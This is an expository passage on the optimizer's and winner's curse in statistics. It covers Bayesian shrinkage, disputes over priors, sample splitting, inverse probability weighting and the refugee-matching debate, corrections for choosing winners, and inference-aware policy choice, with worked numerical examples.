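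If w is more than 1/3, the city chooses childcare alone and gets 1.5 points less than it expected. If w is less than 1/3, it does nothing, which is better, but it still expects a value between 0.5 and 1.5 and gets zero. No weight between 0 and 1 leads it to offer both.

The remedy is to include the interactions with a small prior variance instead of leaving them out, so that the data can still move the estimates away from the prior, which a variance of zero would prevent. If there are too many interactions to list, the city can do this in a single step by shrinking each programme's average rating toward the additive model's prediction instead of toward a common mean. The difference between the rating and the prediction then represents all the missing terms together.

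In the earlier example, ten components each add 1 point, but a programme with all ten is worth 0. The additive model predicts 9.9 for the full programme. Across the 1,024 programmes, the gaps between the true values and the additive predictions have a variance of about 0.1. With ten ratings per programme, the sampling variance is also 0.1, so the weight on each gap is 0.5. If the full programme's average rating is 0, its corrected value is about 5. This is far too high, but still well below the 9 points for a programme with nine components, so the city would choose one of those, which is the best available result.

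This protection works only if the city has tried the full programme. If the city had no ratings for it, the corrected value would stay at 9.9 and the city would choose it. A hierarchical prior could widen the uncertainty around that figure, but it would not show which untried combination was the bad one.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Estimation errors can have heavy tails when most pilots run as planned but a few go badly wrong, for example because of a data entry mistake. The largest estimates should then be shrunk more than they would be under a normal model.

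Suppose true values have a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.1. In 95% of pilots, the error in the average rating also has a variance of 0.1, so the right weight is 0.5. The other 5% are faulty and have an error variance of 1.9, so the right weight is 0.05. The city can't see which pilots are faulty, but the further a rating is from 5, the more likely it is to come from a faulty one. The city can use Bayes' theorem to calculate that probability for each rating, then use it to average the two weights.

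| Average rating | Chance that the pilot was faulty | Average true value | Value under a normal error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3% | 5.24 | 5.17 |
| 6 | 14% | 5.44 | 5.34 |
| 6.5 | 72% | 5.26 | 5.52 |
| 7 | 99% | 5.11 | 5.69 |

The normal model in the last column uses the correct overall error variance of 0.19, which gives every programme a weight of 0.34. It shrinks ordinary ratings too much and extreme ratings too little. With 32 programmes, there is an 81% chance that at least one pilot is faulty, so the wrong amount of shrinkage matters most for the programme the city is likely to choose.

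The ranking also changes, because a programme rated 6 is worth more on average than one rated 7. This could not happen with normal errors, by Tweedie's formula.

Heavy tails in the true values have the opposite effect. Suppose the errors always have a variance of 0.1, but 5% of programmes come from a group whose true values have a variance of 1.9. A programme rated 7 then probably comes from that group, and the average true value of programmes with that rating is 6.89.

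The two situations produce exactly the same distribution of ratings, because in both cases a rating is the sum of the same two random parts, and only the roles of those parts differ. However many programmes the city pilots, it can't tell from their average ratings alone whether a programme rated 7 is worth about 5.1 or 6.9. It can find out by piloting the same programme again. If the first pilot was faulty, the new rating will probably be close to 5, whereas an exceptional programme will probably get close to 7 again.

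In repeated experiments at Meta, using a common weight shrank the best results too far, which suggests that exceptional effects were a greater concern there than exceptional errors. An organization whose largest estimates come from hurried or unreplicated studies has more reason to worry about exceptional errors.

### When nobody can justify a prior

The remedies so far require many comparable options or repeated measurements, and charities and governments often have neither when they compare options. Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (April 2019) that Bayesian corrections are usually unrealistic in such cases.

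Chris Smith accepts that Smith and Winkler's correction may work very well for an organization that has its past estimates and precise measurements of what happened. But few charitable programmes have such records, and some causes are entirely new. He therefore calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple one whose solution requires something people usually don't have.

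He then criticises two ways of making up for the missing data. The first is to treat all possible outcomes as equally probable. This is sometimes a good rule of thumb, but he objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". A short calculation supports him. Suppose we know only that a charity saves a life for between $1,000 and $9,000. If every cost in that range is equally probable, $9,000 saves about 2.5 lives on average. But the same range means that $9,000 saves between one and nine lives, and if every number in between is equally probable, the average is 5. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but one gives about twice the value of the other.

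The other substitute is intuition. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky has argued that an intuitive prior may be more accurate than a formal one, because his mind draws on far more information than he could write into a formula. Chris Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight but doubts that they are priors. Smith argues that anyone who had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, yet Karnofsky says explicit adjustments are rarely possible. Smith thinks that adjusting estimates by intuition is ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian gives it undeserved mathematical authority.

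He also expects people's guesses to differ enormously. He suggests that if several atheists had to estimate the probability that an all-powerful god exists, some might say 10%, others 1% and others 0.001%. All of these are low, but if the probability is multiplied by a very large benefit, the choice of guess could entirely determine the decision.

**Why the choice of prior matters.** Suppose a city can fund either a new programme, which has a single rating of 8 with a standard error of 1, or a familiar programme that it knows is worth 6.5. Two officials agree that new programmes are worth 5 on average but disagree about how much their worth varies.

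| Prior standard deviation | Corrected value after one rating of 8 | After 25 ratings averaging 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

After one rating, the first official would fund the familiar programme and the second would fund the new one, but after 25 ratings both would fund the new one. Their disagreement over the prior affects the decision only while the evidence is weak, which is also when the correction is largest.

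One reply from readers who disagreed with Chris Smith was that the city can't avoid the question by refusing to state a prior. Taking the rating of 8 at face value amounts to using a weight of 1, and preferring the familiar programme amounts to using a weight below 0.5. Smith anticipates this argument, quoting the AI researcher Nate Soares, who writes that people must turn their uncertainty into probabilities to act. Smith responds that he doesn't have to use probability theory to decide. That is true, but it doesn't make the implied weight any more reasonable. If anything, his argument counts more against uncorrected estimates than shrunken ones, since hardly anyone would defend the unlimited prior that uncorrected estimates imply.

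Another reply was that the curse affects the ranking only when some options have better evidence than others. This is true for options that share a prior, so the problem arises in fewer cases. Chris Smith, who is mainly concerned with choices among programmes that are all poorly understood, answered that the evidence for some of them is still weaker than for others, and that it is hard to know by how much.

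One alternative is to favour options that look good under several models, which can reduce the effect of a mistake in any one of them. But the number of models that an option passes is also a noisy score, and the option with the highest score will tend to have been lucky. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share a mistaken assumption.

A more technical objection is that the proof holds for any prior, however absurd. It shows only that the average disappointment is zero under the chooser's own probabilities, not that the corrected values will match later measurements. Defenders of the correction reply that all reasoning starts from assumptions that might be wrong. An organization can at least check its assumptions if it eventually observes the results, but in many cases it never does.

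GiveWell admits in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it does not know whether its adjustments for the curse are correct, because it rarely observes the true values needed to check them. It plans to rely more on evidence from outside its models, such as expert opinion and historical track records, instead of making the models more elaborate, but says it has not fully worked out how to apply this evidence consistently across programmes.

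### Dawid's selection paradox

In a 1994 paper, the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that, under Bayesian theory, an estimate of the top option that has been corrected with a prior needs no further correction for having come first. The posterior already takes account of all the data, so it is the same whether someone chose the option in advance or after seeing the results. Classical statistics requires an adjustment for selection, which seems sensible, and Dawid called the conflict a selection paradox.

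Stephen Senn tested the Bayesian claim with a simulation of drug screening in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008). Each run had ten compounds, whose true effects came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The estimates had an error variance of 4, so the right weight on each estimate was 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Senn picked a compound at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest estimate in another 500. He plotted true effects against estimates and fitted a line to each group. The slopes were 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the selected ones. The selected compounds had higher estimates, but the same weight corrected both groups.

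This correction does not depend on the number of compounds or the results of the other nine. Senn explains that a prior with a known mean and variance already describes the whole population of possible compounds, so nine more noisy results add nothing. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) illustrates how much knowledge this assumes with random samples of true values drawn from a normal prior. Samples of 10 and 100 gave a poor picture of the prior's shape, and even 1,000 gave only a fair one. A prior can be vague about one compound and still be "infinitely informative" about itself, as Senn (2012) puts it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*.

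Dawid considered this certainty unreasonable. He was criticizing conjugate priors, which are convenient priors that keep the same mathematical form after the update, such as a normal prior for normal data. Few people who use one know the population it describes.

Senn's alternative is a hierarchical prior in which the compounds belong to a chemical class. The class has an unknown average effect φ, which varies across classes with variance 1 − γ², and the compounds in the class vary around φ with variance γ². The total variance is still 1, so the prior for a single compound hasn't changed. But the other compounds' results now provide information about φ, and therefore about that compound.

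In Senn's numerical example, the error variance is 0.5, the top compound has an estimate of 3, and the others have an average estimate of 1. A simple prior with a mean of zero gives the top compound a corrected value of 2. The hierarchical prior gives these values, calculated from Senn's formula:

| Variance within the class (γ²) | 10 compounds | 100 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
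| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.13 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The other compounds average 1, which suggests that the whole class is better than the prior mean of zero and raises the corrected value. But if compounds within the class are similar, an estimate of 3 is probably mostly error, which lowers the corrected value. At a γ² of 0.5, the two effects cancel out for these estimates.

The hierarchical prior therefore doesn't always shrink the top estimate more, and it doesn't add a penalty for being the highest. Senn's formula gives the same answer whether or not the compound came first, given the compound's own estimate and the average of the others. An estimate needs a correction for selection only if it leaves out some of the results, as when a company looks only at the tests that passed.

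This partly reconciles the two approaches, but Senn finds the solution "a little disturbing". The analyst can't estimate how much classes differ from one another using results from a single class, so γ² has to come from other knowledge. In the table, the corrected value with 100 compounds ranges from about 1 to 2.2, depending on the γ² chosen. The city has the same problem if all its programmes come from one family and it wants to judge how good that family is.

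In a short comment on Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that when people select what to estimate after looking at the data, the result's sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated". The formula for a wrong weight shows why. For a programme chosen at random, the distance y − m averages zero, so using a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5 causes no bias on average. But the same mistake causes a bias of 0.28 points for the highest-rated of 32 programmes and 0.44 points for the highest-rated of 1,024.

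## How can the claimed value of a chosen combination be checked?

The city can check its chosen programme by measuring it again, or by setting aside some of its ratings before it chooses. Both checks work because errors in the new or set-aside ratings did not influence the choice. When a rule recommends different options to different people, analysts can instead look at the people who happened to receive what the rule recommends for them. All of these checks require data, and some also lead to a slightly worse choice.

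### Measuring the winner again

If all 32 programmes are equally good, the saturated model overestimates its top programme by 0.65 points on average. The average of ten fresh ratings of that programme doesn't have this bias, but its standard error is 0.32. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 fresh ratings, almost a third as many as in the original pilot.

The city shouldn't average the old and new ratings, because with ten of each, the result would still be 0.33 too high on average. Retesting several finalists and taking the best also brings back part of the overestimate. With four equally good finalists and ten new ratings each, the highest new average is again about 0.33 too high.

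Fresh ratings can also reveal errors that the whole pilot shared. If the original raters were all half a point too generous, a new group of raters might expose this, but held-back ratings from the original group would not.

### Splitting the ratings

With sample splitting, the city could use five of each programme's ten ratings to choose a winner and then report the average of the winner's other five. That average is unbiased, but each step uses only half the ratings. The table assumes true values vary around 5 with a variance of 0.1, as in the earlier shrinkage example.

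| Ratings per programme for choosing | Ratings per programme for checking | Average true value of the choice | Standard error of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.46 | no check |
| 8 | 2 | 5.44 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.27 | 0.35 |

An even split wastes most of the 160 ratings that the city holds back, because only five of them are for the winner. If the city can wait, it does better to choose after 160 ratings and then collect 160 new ones for the winner alone. This reduces the standard error of the check from 0.45 to 0.08.

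Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. But the halves may pick different programmes, so the average may not describe either one. It estimates the value of choosing with half the data, and that value is 5.38 here. The programme that leads when all ten ratings are used is worth 5.46 on average, so if the city funds that one, the cross-fitted figure is slightly too low.

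Splitting offers less protection when a second model, rather than an average of held-back ratings, values the choice, because two models of the same form can make the same mistake, as in the straight-line and ridge examples. Splitting can also use a lot of data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* describes the most effective version as needing four samples: one to fit the model that guides the choice, one to make the choice, one to fit the model that values it, and one to calculate the value. With 320 ratings, the city would have 80 for each step, fewer than three per programme.

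Some methods, such as the Optimizer's Information Criterion, reuse the full data and subtract an estimate of the bias. They don't require setting data aside, but they generally assume that noise is the only source of error.

### Using only the cases that match

Suppose the city wants a rule that recommends different programmes to different people. Such a rule helps only if people's characteristics interact with the programmes. No group in the pilot followed the rule as a whole, so the city has no average rating for it. But if the pilot assigned programmes at random, some people received what the rule would have recommended, and inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only their outcomes:

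estimated value of the rule = (1/N) Σ mᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

Here yᵢ is person i's outcome, mᵢ is 1 if that person received the recommended programme and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of receiving it. If someone had a one in four chance of receiving the recommended programme and did receive it, their outcome is counted four times. On average, each person's contribution therefore equals the outcome they would have under the rule.

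Suppose a pilot assigned each of eight people either coaching, with probability 3/4, or childcare, with probability 1/4. The rule recommends childcare for parents and coaching for everyone else.

| | Parents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 4 |
| Recommended programme | Childcare | Coaching |
| Probability of receiving it | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Ratings from those who received it | 8 | 5, 6, 7 |
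| Weight of each rating | 4 | 4/3 |

The weighted ratings add up to 4 × 8 + (4/3) × 18 = 56, and dividing by eight people gives an estimate of 7. The estimate doesn't use the other four people's ratings. One parent's rating has half the total weight, so if that parent had given a 6 instead of an 8, the estimate would have been 6.

The method needs no model of outcomes, but the city must know the assignment probabilities, and every recommended programme must have had some chance of being assigned. One person's placement must not affect another's outcome. The city must also choose the rule using other data; otherwise the ordinary optimizer's curse returns.

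The noise grows with the number of combinations because, if a pilot assigns each of N people to one of K programmes with equal probability, only about N/K of them get the programme that a given rule would choose. The next table assumes outcomes with a standard deviation of 1.

| Components | Programmes | Expected matches among 320 people | People needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
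| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0003 | about 105 million |

With ten components and 320 people, there is a 73% chance that nobody matches at all.

These figures are for a version of IPW that divides by the total weight of the matches. The basic formula divides by N and is even noisier. With five components and ratings around 5, its estimate is about 3.5 if seven people happen to match and about 6.5 if 13 do.

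Augmented IPW reduces the noise with the help of a model. It starts with the model's prediction for everyone under the rule, then uses the matching cases to correct it:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [predictionᵢ + mᵢ(yᵢ − predictionᵢ)/πᵢ]

Suppose a model fitted to other data predicts 10 for parents who get childcare and 6 for others who get coaching. Its own estimate of the rule's value is 8. The one matching parent gave a rating of 8, so the prediction was 2 too high. The errors for the other three matches cancel out, but this one counts four times and lowers the estimate by 1, to 7. Model-based evaluation leaves out this correction and would give 8. If the assignment probabilities are right, a poor model makes the corrected estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

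### The refugee-matching dispute

Resettlement agencies in the United States decide where newly arrived refugees will live. In 2018, a team led by Kirk Bansak proposed using past employment records to predict each refugee's employment in each location, then choosing the placements with the highest predicted employment. Ahani and others developed a similar method in 2021. The two papers reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, all from model-based evaluation.

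*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* tests this kind of evaluation on artificial refugees, set up so that no placement policy can raise the expected number who find work. Each refugee's chance of employment is the sum of a personal part and a location part, with no interaction between them. Suppose two refugees contribute 10 and 30 percentage points, and two towns with one place each contribute 5 and 20. The refugees' chances add up to 65 points under either placement, so placement can affect who finds work but not the expected total.

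The simulation copies the published distributions of refugees' characteristics and the shares sent to each of 43 locations. In each run, a model learned from 33,000 past cases and then placed 1,000 new refugees, with as many places in each location as the new cases had originally filled there. The study tried three kinds of model:

- Boosted trees, the kind that Bansak's team had used, claimed an employment gain of around 60%.
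- LASSO and a type of random forest claimed moderate gains, though in other versions of the simulation their bias was larger than that of the boosted trees.
- Re-evaluating the same placements with models fitted to resampled training data, as Ahani's team had done, left the LASSO bias in place. It reduced the bias of the boosted trees, which was still large.

All of these gains were false. IPW was right on average, but its individual estimates varied too much to be useful. With 1,000 refugees and 43 locations, its standard error is about 10 percentage points if a third of refugees find work. A 60% gain over that rate would be about 20 points, so a single estimate could barely distinguish it from no gain.

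The paper calls this the "medium data" problem: there are enough records for a model to look accurate and stable, but too few matching cases to reveal errors in its estimates. The simulations show that this method of evaluation would produce a large estimated gain whether or not there was a real one, though the paper warns that they do not prove the real placement policies ineffective.

The same paper surveys articles published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. A keyword search found 875, and a language model narrowed them to 111 based on their titles and abstracts. The researchers read those 111 in full and found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 valued the decision with exactly the same model used to choose it.

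Twenty-five of the 53 defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers one journal and doesn't measure how much any particular claim was inflated, but it suggests that few authors in this field check their claims in a way that could expose the curse.

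The critics sent their argument to both teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues replied in May with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), which reports IPW and augmented IPW estimates from real placements by a large resettlement agency. They reused the models and placements from the 2018 paper and also tested new models on all of the agency's 2016 placements. Without matching, about 34% of refugees found work. The table shows four of the paper's ten analyses, with gains in percentage points and 95% intervals in brackets.

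| Data | Model's claim | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Pooling treats all locations that received less than 1% of refugees as a single destination. Anyone the algorithm sends there is assigned to one of those locations at random. This avoids very large weights but loses any benefit from choosing among the small locations.

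All ten IPW estimates are positive, although four of their intervals include zero. Six are higher than the corresponding model estimates. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models may have captured real interactions between refugees and locations but underestimated their size, because both kinds of model pull predictions toward the average.

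The reply makes it fairly likely that matching has some real benefit. But the ten analyses largely reuse the same refugees, so they are not independent confirmations. Their intervals are also too wide to show that the claimed gains were accurate. In the first row, the IPW interval runs from no gain to more than twice the claimed gain. Pulling predictions toward the average doesn't guarantee cautious estimates either, since boosted trees do this and still produced the false 60% in the simulation.

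The estimates also assume that past placements were effectively random. Bansak and colleagues base this assumption on statistical checks and conversations with the agency. They also repeated the analysis with placement probabilities estimated from refugees' recorded characteristics. If staff also used unrecorded information, the weights could be wrong. A trial that randomly chose which refugees to place by algorithm would remove this doubt.

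### Pooling 75 combinations in India

Another approach is to reduce the number of combinations before choosing among them. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, did this in an experiment on childhood immunization in the Indian state of Haryana. The state government wanted to find the best policy to expand, and the experiment combined three components:

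- **Phone credit for parents:** none, or one of four schemes. The total was high or low, and the payments were either equal or rose with each vaccination.
- **Reminders by text and voice message:** for none, 33% or 66% of parents.
- **Local ambassadors:** none, or one of four types. The researchers picked them at random, or villagers nominated people who were good at spreading information, trusted for advice, or both.

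This makes 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 combinations, tested in 915 villages. That is about 12 villages per combination, too few to estimate each one precisely.

Banerjee and colleagues developed a method called treatment variant aggregation. It groups combinations that differ only in dose, such as 33% and 66% reminders, and then proceeds in steps:

- It rewrites the value model so that each coefficient measures the extra effect of a higher dose within one type of combination.
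- LASSO selects which of these coefficients to keep. They belong to overlapping variables, which can mislead LASSO, so the method first transforms the data to remove the correlation.
- If a higher dose adds nothing, the method pools the two doses. If a whole combination adds nothing to the status quo, the method prunes it.
- Ordinary least squares then estimates the effects of the policies that remain.

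The city could use the same idea if its 32 programmes were eight distinct ones, each in four equivalent versions. Each pooled programme would have 40 ratings and a standard error of 0.16. If the city knew the groups in advance and all eight programmes were equally good, expected disappointment would fall from 0.65 to 0.23.

In Haryana, four pooled policies remained in the analysis of total immunizations. The best policy combined reminders, rising payments and ambassadors who were good at spreading information. It increased measles vaccinations, which the researchers used as a sign of full immunization, by an estimated 4.02 per village per month, or 55%. Correcting for the choice of the highest of several estimates lowered this to 3.26, or 44%, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 6.25.

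The policy with the largest effect delivered 36.0 immunizations per $1,000, fewer than the 43.6 under the status quo, because the government also had to pay parents who would have come anyway. The most cost-effective policy used reminders and ambassadors who spread information, without payments, and increased immunizations per dollar by 9.1%. The correction hardly changed this figure.

The winning policies depended on interactions between their components. The method did not select payments, reminders or information-spreading ambassadors on their own, perhaps because ambassadors are more useful when they have something concrete to pass on. But Banerjee and colleagues set a very strict threshold to avoid false positives, so they may have missed weaker effects of single components.

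Pooling reduces the data needed, but it relies on the strong assumption that neighbouring doses have either the same effect or clearly different ones. If the real difference is small, the method could pool doses that it should keep separate. The method also uses the same data to choose the groups and to make the final estimates, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally proved the correction valid after this kind of selection. When they resampled their data, the same policy ranked first for cost-effectiveness 96% of the time, but the policy with the largest estimated effect on immunizations ranked first for that effect only 77% of the time.

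### A correction that depends on the runner-up

The correction in the Haryana study comes from *Inference on Winners*, by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey. It uses the fact that the winner's estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's, and it needs no prior or second sample.

For independent, normally distributed estimates, the winner's estimate then follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value that would put the observed estimate at the median of this distribution. It is too high half the time and too low half the time.

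The size of the correction depends on how far the winner is ahead. The table shows this for two options, in standard errors of one estimate. The last column is for the hybrid version described below.

| Winner's lead | Basic correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 3.30 | 2.57 |

This explains the two results from Haryana. The policy with the largest effect was only slightly ahead of the runner-up, so its estimate fell from 4.02 to 3.26. The most cost-effective policy was well ahead of its runner-up, the status quo, so its estimate barely changed.

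When the winner is nearly tied with another option, the basic correction can be enormous, and its confidence interval can be infinitely long. The hybrid method limits the correction. It first calculates an interval for each option, wide enough that all the intervals contain their options' true values with high probability (99.5% in the Haryana study). It then considers only true values within the winner's interval. With two options, this rules out corrections of more than about three standard errors.

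Even the hybrid correction can be too severe when many options are close together. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues with 75 unpooled combinations, it reduced the top estimate by as much as 89%. Pooling the combinations first left fewer close options and led to much smaller corrections. The hybrid correction needs no extra data, but its estimate is very uncertain when the top options are close.

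### Which correction suits which aim

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They distinguished three aims: predicting how the chosen treatment will perform, estimating the value of the best treatment, and choosing well. The table lists the methods they recommend for keeping average bias low. Its first column gives the true difference between the treatments in standard deviations of an individual outcome.

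| Difference | To value the chosen treatment | To value the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction |

To use the bootstrap, analysts draw many new samples from the data, pick a winner in each, and use these repeated choices to estimate how much the winning average is inflated. They then subtract that amount from the original estimate. They can vary the size of the new samples, but small ones often make the correction too large.

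The city is more likely to choose the better programme if it uses all its data. If two programmes differ by 0.3 points and have ten ratings each, with s = 1, the city picks the wrong one 25% of the time. If it holds back half the ratings for checking, this rises to 32%. The city could choose with all the data and use a different method to forecast the result, but it would then need to ensure that the forecast describes the programme it chose.

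Removing bias can also make it harder to justify a change. Suppose a company with a well-tested website needs to know whether a new design is better. A corrected estimate of the improvement is less biased but usually varies more, so its confidence interval may include zero even when the new design is better. Berman and colleagues recommend other methods for reliable intervals, including the hybrid correction when the difference between treatments is moderate. However, they found that the hybrid intervals were often wider than necessary.

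These recommendations depend on the true difference between the treatments, which is usually what the experiment is meant to measure. A company with many past experiments can estimate how large such differences tend to be. In simulations based on results from an online testing platform, where many changes had no effect and others had small ones, cross-fitting had the smallest average bias in estimating the chosen treatment's value, while Bayesian shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error.

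### Choosing a gain that the data can confirm

The checks described so far come after the choice, but an organisation can also choose an option partly because its gain will be easy to confirm. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) call this approach inference-aware in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. They look for rules that balance a high predicted gain against the chance that an IPW test will find that gain statistically significant.

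They applied it to an experiment in which a US pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. To find a rule for choosing the best message for each patient, they trained a model on data from about 475,000 patients, then used IPW to test its recommendations on another 203,000.

| Rule | Gain on the test data | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
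| Highest predicted outcome for each patient | 3.5% | No |
| Inference-aware, less cautious | About 3.5% | At the 95% level |
| Inference-aware, more cautious | About half as much | At the 99% level |

The model's estimated gain for the first rule was 20%. Only about one in 23 of the 203,000 test patients had received the recommended message, which leaves around 9,000 useful cases. About a quarter of all patients got vaccinated, so a 3.5% relative gain is only 0.9 percentage points, and the standard error is about half a point.

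The inference-aware rules stay closer to the original random assignment. They can choose a patient's message at random from several, with different probabilities. As a result, more of the test patients provide information about the rule, and their weights are less extreme. The less cautious rule recommends a single message for 47% of patients, while the more cautious rule always chooses at random, on average from about nine of the 23 options.

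The less cautious rule seems to offer greater certainty with almost no downside, but Bastani and colleagues appear to have chosen both rules after testing a range of rules on the same patients. If so, the reported significance is somewhat too favourable. A test on new patients could confirm the result.

They also simulated refugee placements with no interactions, small interactions or medium interactions between refugees and locations. The model predicted very large gains in all three cases. With no interactions, none of the inference-aware rules showed a significant gain. With small interactions, some of them showed gains that were significant at the 99% level, but the gain from the rule with the highest predicted employment was not significant even at the 95% level.

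**Pessimistic choice** ranks options by a lower bound instead of their estimates. Suppose one programme has a single rating of 7 and another has 19 ratings that average 6. With s = 1, subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives lower bounds of 5.0 and 5.6, so the city would choose the second. This protects it from lucky results for rarely tested programmes, but it could make the city pass over an excellent programme it has hardly tried. In a balanced pilot analysed with the saturated model, every programme has the same standard error, so the ranking doesn't change.

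Selection also biases the winner's lower bound. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the true value, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 32 independent bounds does. To reduce that chance to 2.5%, the city would have to subtract about 3.2 standard errors from each estimate. With ten ratings per programme, that is a full point.
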